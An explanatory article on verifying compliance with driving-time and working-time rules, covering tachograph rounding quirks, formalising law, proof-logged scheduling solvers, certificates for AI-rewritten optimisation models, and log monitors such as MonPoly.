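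Fernández-Duque, Joosten and colleagues (2021), in *To drive or not to drive*, show that the outcome is highly sensitive to small changes in the input, so that nearly identical driving patterns can come out as lawful and unlawful. It is easy to construct an example. Imagine that a driver in a slow queue drives for 19 seconds, stops for 21 and drives for 20, and that this repeats every minute for five hours. Now let a second tachograph record the same journey with a clock on which each minute begins one second later:

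| Clock | Driving | Rest | Driving | Label under Rule 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tachograph | 19 s | 21 s | 20 s | Rest |
| Second tachograph | 18 s | 21 s | 21 s | Driving |

On the first device, the stop is the longest activity in every minute, so the log shows five hours of rest. On the second, the stop and the final stretch of driving are equally long, so the device records the later one, and the log shows five hours of continuous driving. That is half an hour more than Article 7 allows without a break. The driver drove for 39 seconds in each minute, or 3 hours and 15 minutes in total, so both logs are very inaccurate even though nobody has tampered with either device.

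The example also shows that a common description of Rule 52 is inaccurate. In the trade press, Transport Engineer's *Every second counts* says that devices manufactured after October 2011 label a minute by its majority activity, so 31 seconds of driving and 29 of rest make a driving minute. This is correct when the minute contains only two stretches, but in the queue, driving takes up 65% of every minute and the first tachograph still records rest.

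The same article reports tests in which the newer devices recorded substantially less daily driving than the older ones. An auditor comparing two drivers' logs therefore needs to know which generation of device recorded each one.

Hardly anyone drives in a pattern like the one in the table for five hours. On real journeys, Joosten and Montoya García say, the driving time recorded by two clocks differs by around 8%, which would be 43 minutes in a nine-hour driving day. They take this figure from other work by the group and do not say how many journeys it is based on. Over a long trip on open roads, minutes rounded up and down should largely cancel out, so a difference that large presumably requires frequent stopping and starting.

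### Do tachographs run on the wrong clock?

The two clocks behind the 8% figure are UTC, the international standard time, and UNIX time, the way many computers count seconds. The law requires tachographs to use UTC. Joosten and Montoya García claim that every tachograph uses UNIX time instead, which ignores leap seconds, and that the two were 27 seconds apart when they wrote. They describe a five-hour pattern that counts entirely as rest on one clock and entirely as driving on the other.

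Leap seconds exist because the Earth's rotation does not match atomic clocks exactly. *The Future of Time* (2011) explains that UTC has included them since 1972 to stay in step with the rotation, and counts 24 up to 2011. Three more were added by the end of 2016, which gives the authors' total of 27.

However, UNIX time and UTC agree except during a leap second, so their minutes begin at the same moment. By the standard definition, a computer calculates UNIX time from the date and time in UTC, treating every day as 86,400 seconds long. Subtracting one UNIX time from another therefore leaves out any leap second that fell between them. A clock would differ from UTC by 27 seconds only if it had been counting since 1972 without inserting any leap seconds.

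No digital tachograph has run for that long. The European Commission dates the first generation to May 2006, and there were four leap seconds between then and the end of 2016. If nobody had ever corrected the clock on a device from the first day, leap seconds would have put it only four seconds off. *Why Synchronized Time is a Fiction* (2026) reports that the body that governs international measurement standards voted in 2022 to abolish leap seconds by 2035, so the error should also stop growing.

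The claim about tachographs is therefore doubtful, at least if "UNIX time" has its usual meaning. Rule 52 is still a problem, because the Commission's regulation lets a tachograph's clock drift by up to two seconds a day, and in the queue example one second is enough to change the verdict. But if the 8% figure comes from a shift of 27 seconds, it probably overstates the effect of real clock errors.

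### Nine hours without a proper break

Article 7 requires a break after 270 minutes of driving but does not limit how long a driver may take to accumulate them. A driver who alternated one minute of driving with one minute of rest could go nine hours before a break was due. Rule 51 closes this loophole by counting any one-minute rest between two minutes of driving as driving.

The rule has no effect on rests of two minutes. Joosten and Montoya García therefore consider a driver who drives for one minute, rests for two and drives for one, and who repeats this 135 times. Each repetition takes four minutes and contains two minutes of driving:

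135 × 4 = 540 minutes, or nine hours

135 × 2 = 270 minutes of driving, or four and a half hours

Here is how this pattern compares with the simpler one:

| Pattern | Total time | Driving after Rule 51 | Article 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 min driving, 1 min rest, 270 times | 540 min | 539 min | Violated |
| 1 min driving, 2 min rest, 1 min driving, 135 times | 540 min | 270 min | Satisfied |

In the second pattern, the driver never rests for more than two minutes at a time in nine hours, yet complies with Article 7. The authors concede that the pattern is artificial, but they doubt that a law meant to prevent tired driving should allow it. Although the driver spends only half of the time driving, Article 7 is about breaks, and two minutes is too short for a meal or a nap.

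An optimiser that maximises driving tends to exploit gaps in the rules because only the limits keep its score from rising. Any pattern that the rules count as less driving than it contains lets the program fit in more. If a program could plan by the second and its score counted real driving, it would exploit the fact that 39 seconds of driving can count as a minute of rest, and it would never reach a driving limit. No truck could usefully run like that, and planning programs do not normally work in seconds.

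The drive from Sunday into Monday is a more practical case. Suppose a driver has already used both extended drives this week. If the inspectorate's software counts a drive in the week it ends, the optimiser can gain an hour this week by letting Sunday's drive run past midnight. This uses up one of next week's two extensions, which does not matter if the driver would not otherwise need it.

The two-minute rests differ in that they don't increase driving by themselves. In nine hours, a driver who takes a normal 45-minute break can drive for 8 hours 15 minutes, compared with 4 hours 30 minutes in the repeated pattern. An optimiser that plans only those nine hours would choose the normal break.

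The score may not distinguish between good and bad rest over a whole day. An 11-hour daily rest leaves 13 hours, of which the driver may normally drive for 9. After the compulsory 45-minute break, 3 hours and 15 minutes are left over. The optimiser can schedule this time as a long lunch or split it into about 97 two-minute pauses across the day. Both schedules contain 540 minutes of driving and get the same score. If anything else in the score slightly favours the short pauses, such as better arrival times at customers, the optimiser will choose them. A human planner would probably not consider such a day, but nothing steers the optimiser away from it unless someone adds a minimum length for rests or a reward for longer ones.

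### Should the law itself be in a formal language?

If legislators had written Regulation 561 in a formal language, they would have had to decide which week a drive from Sunday into Monday belongs to. But the two-minute loophole might well have survived, because it follows from rules that are already precise. Joosten and Montoya García also say that some of their examples could have gone unnoticed in code.

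A formal text lets legislators look for such consequences in advance. They could use a program to check whether any legal log contains nine hours without a rest of more than two minutes, and change the draft if one does. Jespersen and colleagues want laws of this type to pass checks for consistency and completeness before anyone applies them. They also discuss the more radical step of making the algorithm or its implementation the official law.

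*Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* compares laws written in ordinary language with laws written in a formal one, using Article 6.1 as its example. The paper translates the article into Gallina, the language of the proof assistant Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Under the formal version, if a list contains the daily driving times of one week, then every entry is at most 10 hours and at most two entries are above 9 hours.

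The main advantages of the formal version are certainty and uniformity. It produces the same result for the same list every time. A developer can prove that a program does exactly what the specification requires, and the proof assistant can check the proof, neither of which is possible with a text in ordinary language. Authorities across Europe now enforce the article with different private programs, and a common specification could make their verdicts agree.

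The Gallina version relies, though, on a separate function that recognises whether a list contains the daily driving times of one week. Whoever writes that function must decide how to treat the drive from Sunday into Monday. The formal language requires this decision, but it doesn't appear in the two lines for Article 6.1. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but someone must still judge whether the specification, including this decision, matches what the legislators wanted.

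The main objection is that most people cannot read such a text. Citizens should be able to foresee the legal consequences of what they do, but few drivers or police officers know Gallina. Public authorities must also give the facts and legal grounds for a decision so that the person affected can contest it. A specification explains how the program works in general, but it does not justify a particular driver's fine. With a law in ordinary language, officials can write a justification that people understand, but it may have little to do with what the software actually calculated. The paper leaves the balance between the two approaches to democratic decision.

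Meeting the duty to give reasons may depend on the data as much as on the language of the law. *Discovering and Explaining Driver Behaviour under HoS Regulations* (2023) describes a company whose experts could not interpret the original tachograph logs, which contained thousands of activities, and needed software to summarise them. A driver contesting a fine is in a worse position. A checker that named the article, the time of the breach and the minutes it had counted would give the driver something specific to dispute, whatever language the law was written in.

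It is hard to tell how often faulty programs lead to wrong decisions. A University of Barcelona poster, which the companies Formal Vindications and Guretruck helped make possible, mentions 22 documented cases in which software errors in this field caused damage, and 31 in which people had to correct automatic decisions that had led to fines. It does not give the total number of checks, so the error rate cannot be calculated from these cases.

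### Keeping the text and the code together

Catala is a programming language for legal rules that Denis Merigoux and colleagues developed in France. Legislators still write in ordinary language, and programmers put the code for each provision next to the legal text it translates so that a lawyer can check one against the other. The language also has a built-in way to state a general rule and its exceptions separately, as statutes usually do. For Article 6.1, the 9-hour limit would be the general rule and the two 10-hour drives would be the exception.

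Joosten and Montoya García class Catala as a semi-natural language, between legal prose and code. NASA's FRET, which accepts requirements in a restricted form of English, uses a similar idea. Such tools are also needed outside road transport. Joosten and Montoya García cite work by Merigoux and colleagues on programming choices that had gone unnoticed in the software for French housing benefits.

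Article 6.1 would be just as unclear in Catala, so the programmer would still have to decide which week the drive from Sunday into Monday belongs to. But that decision would appear beside the article, where a lawyer could notice it and object.

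## What a solver's proof adds to its schedule

Anyone with the clinic's roster and the rules can test the roster against the rest rule, confirm that every shift has one worker and add up the penalties for broken requests, without needing anything else. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* that a plan is its own certificate, meaning evidence that a program can check.

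Other claims also concern schedules that nobody has written down:

- No legal schedule existed.
- This was the cheapest legal schedule.
- The model that the optimiser solved, which someone had rewritten to make it faster, is equivalent to the original.

An employer could use the first claim to excuse a breach. It might argue that two nurses were ill and the program reported that no legal roster existed, so somebody had to have a short rest. An auditor can refute this by producing a single legal roster, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Trying every roster is rarely possible. With ten nurses and two shifts a day, there are 90 ways to staff a day and about 5 × 10^54 ways to staff four weeks.

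The report from the solver, the program that carries out the search, is not enough either. *Certifying Parity Reasoning Efficiently Using Pseudo-Boolean Proofs* (Gocht and Nordström, 2022) reports that the best solvers sometimes return solutions that violate the constraints or wrongly claim that a solution is optimal. It adds that testing has done little to solve this problem and that modern solvers are too complex to verify formally.

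Proof logging avoids the need to trust the solver. The solver writes down a proof of its answer as it searches, and a much simpler program checks the proof. The check exposes any wrong answer, even one caused by faulty hardware, though it does not show that the solver is free of bugs. Gocht and Nordström also note that a third party can store such proofs and audit them later with independently developed software.

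### Two workers and three shifts

Suppose Cleo is ill on a busy Saturday, leaving the clinic with only Ada and Ben to cover three shifts: 07:00 to 15:00, 10:00 to 18:00 and 14:00 to 22:00. Each shift needs one person, and nobody can work two shifts at once. All three shifts overlap between 14:00 and 15:00, so two people can't cover them.

To prove it formally, let A1 be 1 if Ada works the first shift and 0 if she doesn't, and define A2, A3, B1, B2 and B3 in the same way. The rules become nine inequalities, and five more lines lead to a contradiction:

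| Line | Inequality | Origin | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | A1 + B1 ≥ 1, A2 + B2 ≥ 1, A3 + B3 ≥ 1 | Every shift needs someone | Reads them from the problem file |
| 4–6 | A1 + A2 ≤ 1, A1 + A3 ≤ 1, A2 + A3 ≤ 1 | Ada can't work two shifts | Reads them from the problem file |
| 7–9 | B1 + B2 ≤ 1, B1 + B3 ≤ 1, B2 + B3 ≤ 1 | Ben can't work two shifts | Reads them from the problem file |
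| 10 | 2A1 + 2A2 + 2A3 ≤ 3 | Sum of lines 4–6 | Repeats the addition |
| 11 | A1 + A2 + A3 ≤ 1 | Line 10 divided by 2 | Divides, and rounds 1.5 down to 1 |
| 12 | B1 + B2 + B3 ≤ 1 | The same two steps for lines 7–9 | Repeats both steps |
| 13 | A1 + A2 + A3 + B1 + B2 + B3 ≥ 3 | Sum of lines 1–3 | Repeats the addition |
| 14 | 0 ≥ 1 | Line 13 minus lines 11 and 12 | Confirms that nothing can satisfy this |

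The rounding in line 11 is valid because people work whole shifts, so the left side is a whole number. The proof also needs the rounding, because all nine original inequalities would hold if Ada and Ben could each work half of every shift.

VeriPB checks proofs of this type. It starts with a list of the problem's inequalities and adds a new one only if a fixed rule allows it. It writes every inequality with "≥", so "A1 + A2 ≤ 1" becomes "(not A1) + (not A2) ≥ 1". It can then combine inequalities by addition alone, and it rounds up when it divides.

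If the solver makes a mistake, the contradiction doesn't appear. For example, if the second and third shifts did not overlap for Ada, line 6 would be missing from the problem. The same steps would then give only A1 + A2 + A3 ≤ 2, and the last line would become 0 ≥ 0, which is true. VeriPB would therefore reject the claim that no roster exists. The claim would be false, because Ada could work the second and third shifts and Ben the first.

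A solver often leaves out the arithmetic and lets the checker fill it in. Its proof could consist of two lines, "A1 = 0" and "0 ≥ 1". To test the first, VeriPB assumes the opposite, that Ada works the first shift. She then can't work the other two, so Ben has to work both, which the rules forbid. The second line then follows because Ben must work the first shift and Ada the other two, which the rules also forbid. This method, called reverse unit propagation, makes proofs shorter but gives the checker more work.

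The Saturday problem is an instance of the pigeonhole principle: if there are more pigeons than holes, some pigeons must share. It is a hard case for DRAT, the standard proof format for solvers that work with "and", "or" and "not" instead of sums. *LeanCSP* (2026) compared DRAT proofs with proofs that use inequalities on increasingly large versions of the problem, with a limit of 600 seconds per run. The number of steps stayed almost constant with inequalities but grew exponentially with DRAT, which timed out at moderate sizes. Staff shortages often have this structure, so inequalities are probably the better format for proving that a roster was impossible.

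The checker could also contain errors. Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues (2026), in *Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB*, therefore pair VeriPB with CakePB, a formally verified backend. *PBLean* (2026) instead checks VeriPB proofs inside the proof assistant Lean, using a checking function whose correctness Lean has verified.

### Proving that no schedule was cheaper

A proof that a schedule has the lowest possible score also ends in a contradiction. Once the solver has found a legal schedule, VeriPB lets it add the requirement that the score be lower than that schedule's. If the contradiction 0 ≥ 1 follows, no better schedule exists.

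The clinic's weekly roster from the first section scored 10, because Ada worked Saturday's day shift against her wishes. Let AF, BF and CF stand for Ada, Ben and Cleo working on Friday evening, and AS, BS and CS for Saturday's day shift. Only Ada and Ben made requests, so a score below 10 means:

10AF + 10AS + 10BF + 10BS ≤ 9

Dividing by 10 and rounding down gives AF + AS + BF + BS ≤ 0, so neither A nor B works either shift. Each shift needs someone, so CF + CS ≥ 2. But the rest rule requires CF + CS ≤ 1, which is a contradiction. These few lines cover all 24,576 legal rosters.

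On larger problems, the solver must make many such arguments. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (Vandesande, Coll and Bogaerts, 2025) studies a solver for MaxSAT, in which every variable is a yes-or-no choice and constraints can be hard or soft. A branch-and-bound solver makes tentative choices and abandons them when they can't lead to a better solution than the best so far. In one of the paper's examples, the best solution so far costs 7. One tentative choice forces a penalty of at least 3, and a second forces another of at least 5. Together they cost at least 8, so a better solution can't contain both. The solver turns this into a short proof by multiplying the two facts by 3 and 5, adding them and combining the result with the requirement that the cost be at most 6.

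### Solvers made for scheduling

Many scheduling programs use constraint programming, in which a single statement can express a complicated rule. Sidorov (2026), in *On Inferring Cumulative Constraints*, defines one of the most common, Cumulative, which requires that the tasks in progress at any moment need no more of a resource than is available. On the clinic's busy Saturday, the resource is staff, with a capacity of two. The solver detects that three shifts need three people at 14:00 and stops. A checker that handles only inequalities cannot accept this step without proof, so the solver has to justify it using inequalities.

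Solvers also derive new rules from old ones. In Sidorov's example, four tasks need 5, 3, 2 and 4 units of a resource that has 7. Any three of them need at least 9, so at most two can run at once. Adding such rules helped him improve 25 lower bounds on the length of benchmark projects, and eight of these bounds followed from the new rules without any search. He also describes a problem with three resources that conventional solvers can't prove impossible, although it is equivalent to a trivially impossible problem with a single machine. A log entry recording that the program found no schedule in the time allowed is therefore very weak evidence that none existed.

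Gocht, McCreesh and Nordström (2022), in *An Auditable Constraint Programming Solver*, built a solver that records which problem it solved and produces a proof for VeriPB. McCreesh's entry in *Proceedings of the 2022 XCSP3 Competition* (2022) describes the Glasgow Constraint Solver, which can log a proof for any problem it can solve. He says the solver is not particularly optimised for performance. At the time, it supported only a few complex constraints, and Cumulative was not one of them.

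In *A Multi-Stage Proof Logging Framework to Certify the Correctness of CP Solvers*, Flippo, Sidorov and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no constraint programming solver could produce proofs without a significant loss of performance. Their main concern was speed, and they proposed generating the proof in several stages. A later paper, *Formally Verified Certification of Constraint Programming Proofs*, notes that this framework lacked a formal definition of a valid proof, and that checking relied on a translation into another format, which users also had to trust. The new version defines the proof system formally.

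### What proofs cost

Vandesande and colleagues added proof logging to MaxCDCL, a leading branch-and-bound solver, and ran it on the problems from the 2024 MaxSAT Evaluation, an annual comparison of solvers. Each run had one processor core, one hour and 32 GB of memory. They then gave VeriPB ten hours and 64 GB to check each proof.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Problems solved without proof logging | 701 |
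| Of these, not solved with proof logging | 6 |
| Median increase in solving time | 19% |
| Slowest tenth of problems | More than 4.61 times the original solving time |
| Proofs checked successfully | 485 of 695 |
| Checks that ran out of time or memory | 202 and 8 |
| Median checking time | 42.94 times the solving time |

Producing a proof usually took little extra time, but checking it took much longer. At the median ratio of checking time to running time, a proof from a ten-minute run would take about seven hours to check. The ratio would presumably be higher if it included the 210 proofs whose checks never finished. Vandesande and colleagues consider the checking time too high for practical use, but expect improvements from a new checker and from proofs with more hints.

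Preliminary tests suggest that the slowest tenth of problems had many penalty terms. This could matter for hospital rosters, because each nurse's requests add terms to the score. However, *The Refutation Gap* (2026) cites work on a different kind of solver whose developers describe the proof overhead as close to that of SAT solving, where proofs have been routine for years.

For audits, slow checking is less of a problem than slow solving. Proof logging adds solving time to every roster the employer makes, but the auditor only needs to check the proofs that matter in a dispute. A check that takes a weekend is acceptable if the breach happened months ago.

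### Models that AI agents rewrite

Specialists often rewrite a model before solving it to make it smaller or faster to solve, and AI agents can now do this too. But a wrong model may look like an improvement. If an agent accidentally drops the rest rule, the solver will probably finish sooner and find a better score.

*RPX* (Bai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for such rewrites of mixed-integer linear programs, which are models with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The checker takes the original model, the new one and a certificate. It accepts if every solution of either model can be converted into a solution of the other that is at least as good. Both models then have the same best score, and if one has no solution, neither does the other.

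The two models need not have the same solutions. In the paper's example, up to two units of goods have to pass through two links in a row. Opening the first link costs 1, opening the second costs 2, and each unit delivered earns 2. An agent replaces the two opening decisions with a single one that costs 3. This removes the option of opening one link and sending nothing, which only wastes money. The certificate has to cover two cases:

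- If nothing passes through, closing both links costs no more than before.
- If at least one unit passes through, each link must be at least half open. A link is either open or closed, so both are open and the cost is 3 in both models.

The conversion back is simple: open both links whenever the combined decision is "open".

Bai and colleagues tested RPX on the 240 problems of MIPLIB 2017, a standard benchmark collection. An AI agent had up to 30 minutes to rewrite each model. RPX accepted all 240 rewrites, with a median checking time of 0.312 seconds and a maximum of 57.8 seconds. It rejected all 12,544 certificates that the team had deliberately made invalid. It also rejected all 240 valid certificates when the team attached them to the wrong models.

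These results show that checking is fast even for very large models. They are weaker evidence of how reliable AI agents are, because the team first selected the rewritten models and then prepared the certificates. The times exclude producing a certificate, and having an agent do the whole job unaided remains future work. RPX may fail to certify a correct rewrite if its rules cannot express the conversion. Its code, about 3,900 lines, has been tested but not formally verified.

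An auditor can check whether a roster was legal without RPX, by testing it against the original rules. The certificate matters when the employer solved a rewritten model and claims that no legal roster existed, or that none was cheaper.

### A valid proof about the wrong model

A proof concerns the model, and the previous section showed how far a model can be from the law. Which errors matter depends on the claim:

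| | "This schedule is legal" | "No legal schedule existed" |
|---|---|---|
| Model stricter than the law | Still holds | May be false |
| Model looser than the law | May be false | Still holds |

The clinic's 11-hour inequality, for example, rejects some split days that Article 3 of the directive allows. A proof based on it might therefore rule out every roster even though one with a split day would have been legal. So where a rule is ambiguous, an employer who claims that no legal schedule existed should have to prove it under the most permissive reading.

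Shortcuts can also make a model too strict. If Ada and Ben are interchangeable, a programmer might add a rule that Ada always takes the first late shift, so that the solver doesn't examine every roster twice. But if Ada is on leave that day, the rule may exclude every legal roster, and the solver will then produce a valid proof that none exists. *The Refutation Gap* acknowledges a similar limitation, that its proofs certify the encoded problem but not the symmetry argument behind the encoding. VeriPB can check such arguments if the solver includes them in the proof instead of the programmer adding the rule beforehand.

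Software that translates a readable model into the solver's input can also introduce errors. Most certificates cover only the input the solver received, which Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues (2026) call a trust gap in *Towards a Certifying Grounder*. Their prototype logs each translation step so that a separate program can check it. However, the check starts from a formal specification, not from the legal text.

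The model also treats the number of staff as fixed. With a third worker on Saturday, there is no contradiction. The proof shows that two people could not cover three shifts, but not whether the employer could have called in someone else or should have hired more people.

### Rounding near a limit

Solvers for mixed-integer programs usually calculate with rounded decimals and tolerate tiny violations. Suppose a solver treats any value within 0.00001 of a whole number as whole. The clinic wants to allow shorter rests when a legal exception applies, so its programmer adds a switch y, which is 1 if the exception applies and 0 if not:

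rest in minutes ≥ 660 − 1,000,000 × y

The large number turns the limit off when y is 1. But if the solver sets y to 0.00001, the right side drops to 650. The program then reports that no exception applies, although the worker gets only 10 hours and 50 minutes of rest. If the programmer had used 660 instead of 1,000,000, the same tolerance would have allowed a shortfall of only 0.4 seconds. Testing the finished roster in whole minutes reveals the error.

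Exact arithmetic can cause the opposite problem. For example, a rule might require three 20-minute breaks to add up to at least an hour, while the model records each break as 0.3333333 hours. The exact total is 0.9999999 hours, so a checker could correctly certify that no schedule satisfies the model. A solver with a tolerance of 0.000001 would accept the same breaks. RPX reads every decimal exactly and allows no tolerance, and Bai and colleagues warn that its conclusions can differ from a solver's near a limit. VeriPB's inequalities contain only whole numbers, so the problem can arise only when the model is converted to that form. Entering times in whole minutes avoids the problem in both cases.

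### Matching the proof to the roster

A certificate refers to particular files. RPX detects a certificate attached to the wrong model, but no checker can determine from the files whether the clinic posted the certified roster. The employer could certify one roster and issue another. It could also add a constraint to the model after a complaint and obtain a valid proof that no legal roster had existed.

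To rule this out, the employer would have to commit to a final version of the model, staff list, roster and proof when it publishes the roster. It could, for example, send a digital fingerprint of each file to the union or the inspectorate. An auditor could then confirm that the files had not changed and compare the certified roster with the published one. Detecting changes to the records of the work itself would need a separate check.

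## Programs that check logs, and how they did in tests

A solver's certificate covers only the model, so an auditor who wants to know whether the roster people worked followed the rules needs a program that reads the log. Some of these programs, called monitors, evaluate a formula event by event. Alignment programs look for the smallest correction that would make the log comply with the rules. A system from the University of Granada parses tachograph logs much as a compiler parses code. Other tools try to extract the specification from a rule written in ordinary language.

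### Monitors

MonPoly is a monitor for first-order temporal logic, in which the clinic's rest rule is:

always (for every person p: start(p) → not once[0, 660) end(p))

A plain "no" would not help a hospital with a thousand employees. As Harvan, Basin and colleagues (2013) explain in *Checking System Compliance by Slicing and Monitoring Logs*, MonPoly therefore drops the outermost "for every" and searches for the cases that break the rule:

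start(p) and once[0, 660) end(p)

For this it only needs a list of the people whose shifts ended less than 660 minutes ago. Suppose Cleo has taken over Ada's Saturday shift. From Friday morning, the check runs as follows:

| Time | Event | Shifts that ended less than 11 hours ago | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fri 07:00 | Ben starts | Ada, Thu 22:00 | – |
| Fri 14:00 | Cleo starts | None | – |
| Fri 15:00 | Ben ends | Ben, Fri 15:00 | – |
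| Fri 22:00 | Cleo ends | Ben, Fri 15:00; Cleo, Fri 22:00 | – |
| Sat 07:00 | Cleo starts | Cleo, Fri 22:00 | Cleo |

At the clinic, this list never has more than two entries, however long the log is. For longer formulas, most monitors in practical use keep a separate memory for each part of the formula. Hublet and colleagues call them treelike, because at every event they evaluate the smallest parts first and work up to the whole. If a rule requires something to happen later, such as a break within six hours, the monitor can't give a verdict until the deadline. MonPoly therefore accepts such rules only if they have a finite deadline.

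A bug in the monitor could make any of its verdicts wrong. Researchers have used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that VeriMon, a monitor for the same logic, follows the logic's definition.

An auditor usually has the complete log before the check begins, so the program doesn't have to read it from front to back. Xie and Hallé (2020), in *Efficient Offline Monitoring of Linear Temporal Logic with Bit Vectors*, turn each part of a formula into a row of bits, with a 1 wherever that part is true. Take the six-minute log dddwrr and the rule that a driver who has done other work must rest before driving again:

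| Part of the formula | Minutes 1 to 6 |
|---|---|
| d | 111000 |
| w | 000100 |
| r | 000011 |
| (not d) until r | 000111 |
| w → ((not d) until r) | 111111 |

The last row contains only ones, so the log is legal. A zero would have marked the minute when the rule failed. Processors can combine 32 or 64 bits in one step, and the program can jump straight to the next 0 or 1. Xie and Hallé report checking millions of events per second, up to 10.8 times as fast as a leading monitor.

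Exceptions are harder to handle, because they are often in a different article from the rule. *Checking Traces for Regulatory Conformance* (Dinesh, Joshi and colleagues, 2008) studied the American regulations for blood banks. One rule requires a hepatitis B test for every donation "except as specified" in another, which exempts source plasma. A programmer could merge the two, but the full testing rule has six exceptions with qualifications of their own, and merged rules can grow exponentially. The team's checker evaluates the exemption separately and attaches a note to every donation the exemption covers. It then uses these notes when it applies the testing rule. This approach would also suit working-time rules. If a hospital exception covered Cleo's short night, the auditor could see from the note which exception applied.

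### Checking 26 billion events at Google

Checking a very large log takes many computers, each checking a part called a slice. Together, these checks must find exactly the violations that checking the whole log would find. For the clinic's rest rule, the auditor can make one slice per person, because nobody's rest depends on another person's shifts. This would not work for the coverage rule, because in a slice with only Cleo's shifts, all the other shifts would look uncovered.

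Slices can also cover periods of time, but then they have to overlap. To judge the shifts that start in a given week, the program needs the last 11 hours of the week before, which adds about 7% to the slice. If a rule depends on the previous 14 days, a program using week-long slices reads every event three times. The compensation rule for truck drivers' weekly rests can depend on any number of earlier weeks, so for that rule the auditor would have to slice by driver.

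Harvan and colleagues tested slicing at Google on about two years of logs from more than 35,000 computers. They extracted 26 billion relevant events, divided them by computer into 10,000 slices and checked the slices with MonPoly on 1,000 machines.

| Policy | Running time |
|---|---|
| Entering login credentials takes at least one second, so that no script can do it | 2 h 4 min |
| The login tool runs only on computers updated in the last three days | 2 h 10 min |
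| Remote sessions last no longer than 24 hours | 11 h 56 min |
| Computers in use on the network update at least every three days | 2 h 32 min |
| A computer that downloads a new configuration applies it within 30 minutes | 2 h 28 min |
| A computer skips an update only if one succeeded in the last 24 hours | 2 h 13 min |

Half of the slices took less than about three minutes each. Checking the policy on remote sessions took much longer because a few slices were very large, including one that took almost 11 hours. More machines would not have helped unless the team had also divided those slices further.

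Logs of working hours are often much smaller. A hospital with 10,000 employees who each work 220 shifts a year records 4.4 million starts and ends, about one six-thousandth of Google's total. Minute-by-minute tachograph logs for 10,000 drivers would contain about 5 billion entries a year, closer to the size of this test.

The study gives evidence of the program's speed but not its accuracy, because the team withheld the violations as sensitive. They give one example of a recurring breach, in which people accessed sensitive resources on Monday from computers that had not yet updated after the weekend. They also say the results helped identify a period when the update process was not working as expected on certain computers.

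Two of the formulas also differ from the written policies. The policy on skipped updates requires a successful update within the last 24 hours, but its formula allows three days. A computer that last updated two days ago and skips the next update therefore breaks the policy but passes the check. The formula for the first policy requires more than 1,000 milliseconds, while the written policy requires "at least 1 second", so an entry of exactly one second would cause a false alarm. Neither MonPoly nor a verified monitor could detect these differences, because both check logs only against the formula they are given.

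### Changing the rule while the monitor runs

An earlier section described how a monitor can switch to a shorter notification deadline using only what it has stored. The clinic's monitor can do the same if the minimum rest falls from 11 hours to 10, but if it rises to 12, the monitor may already have deleted a shift that ended 11.5 hours ago. This gap closes one hour after the change, when the stored list covers the full 12 hours. For a rule about weekly hours, such a gap could last for days.

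Hublet and colleagues prove that an algorithm can decide, for any two rules in past-time metric temporal logic, whether a treelike monitor can always switch from one to the other. In the worst case this takes an enormous amount of computation, as the problem is EXPSPACE-complete if time advances in whole units and far harder if it is continuous. The difficulty depends on the length of the rules, not the length of the log, so short rules may still be manageable. They have formalised their definitions and main reductions in the proof assistant Lean, but this doesn't cover the code of any particular monitor.

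An auditor with the full log can avoid the problem by checking the period before the change against the old rule and the period after it against the new one. The second check also needs enough of the earlier log to cover the new rule's look-back period.

### Alignment: the cheapest correction

Monitors identify breaches but do not show what should have happened instead. Alignment, a method from research on business processes, looks for the legal log most similar to the recorded one. Ramezani, Fahland and colleagues, in *Diagnostic Information for Compliance Checking of Temporal Compliance Requirements*, allow three kinds of edit: removing an event that should not have happened, inserting a missing one, and changing an event's time. Each edit has a penalty, and the program searches for the set of edits that makes the log legal with the lowest total penalty.

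Take three events from Cleo's log: her shift ends on Friday at 22:00, the next starts on Saturday at 07:00, and that one ends at 15:00. Suppose removing an event costs 10, changing an end time costs 3 and changing a start time costs 1. Some possible corrections are:

| Correction | Cost |
|---|---|
| Start on Saturday at 09:00 | 1 |
| End on Friday at 20:00 | 3 |
| Remove the end of Friday's shift from the log | 10 |
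| Remove the start and end of Saturday's shift | 20 |

The program reports the first correction, so the diagnosis is that Cleo started too early on Saturday.

The diagnosis depends on the penalty the user chooses for each kind of change to the log. Ramezani and colleagues recommend giving common deviations low penalties, so that the correction with the lowest total penalty is also the most probable. If the clinic's staff often forget to clock out on time, changing an end time should carry a lower penalty than changing a start time. The program would then report that Friday's shift should have ended at 20:00, which might mean that the log is wrong and Cleo had enough rest. The recorded log breaks the rule with either set of penalties.

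In this scheme, the penalty for moving an event doesn't depend on how far it moves. Starting at 10:00 would carry the same penalty as starting at 09:00, so the corrected time isn't necessarily the nearest legal one. In one of the paper's examples, a course of antibiotics must begin at least 168 hours after the previous one, which ended at hour 54. Hour 222 would have been late enough, but the correction moves the start to hour 242. An auditor who wants to know how much rest was missing would need to calculate it from the limit.

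Ramezani and colleagues applied the method to 1,408 building-permit cases from five Dutch municipalities. Municipalities had to process each application within eight weeks, plus any time waiting for additional information from the applicant. The program first checked whether events had occurred in the right order and found 44 apparent violations, of which only 4 were real. Most of the other 40 were due to inaccurate timestamps and data-entry mistakes.

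The deadline results cover 1,364 cases, the total without those 44. In 233 of them, or 17%, the municipality missed the deadline. The average delay was three or four months, depending on the municipality, and the longest was 15 months. The paper gives no count of false alarms for the deadline. Small timestamp errors could hardly explain delays of several months, but a wrong year or a missing entry could.

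The team then looked for the cause. In the cases that met the deadline, officials had asked for additional information within two months of the application, while in all the late cases they had asked later. Part of this follows from the rule itself, because an official who asks after more than eight weeks has already missed the deadline. It is more informative that no case with an early request was late. This finding is of practical use to officials, and the verdicts alone would not have provided it.

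### Parsing a driver's week

*Discovering and Explaining Driver Behaviour under HoS Regulations* describes the Granada system, which treats a tachograph log like a sentence with a grammar. A week consists of working days followed by a weekly rest, a day consists of driving sequences followed by a daily rest, and a sequence consists of driving, other work and breaks. The team translated this grammar into a planning problem. The planner takes the actions already in the log and looks for a way to fit them into the grammar, whereas a planner normally looks for actions that lead to a goal.

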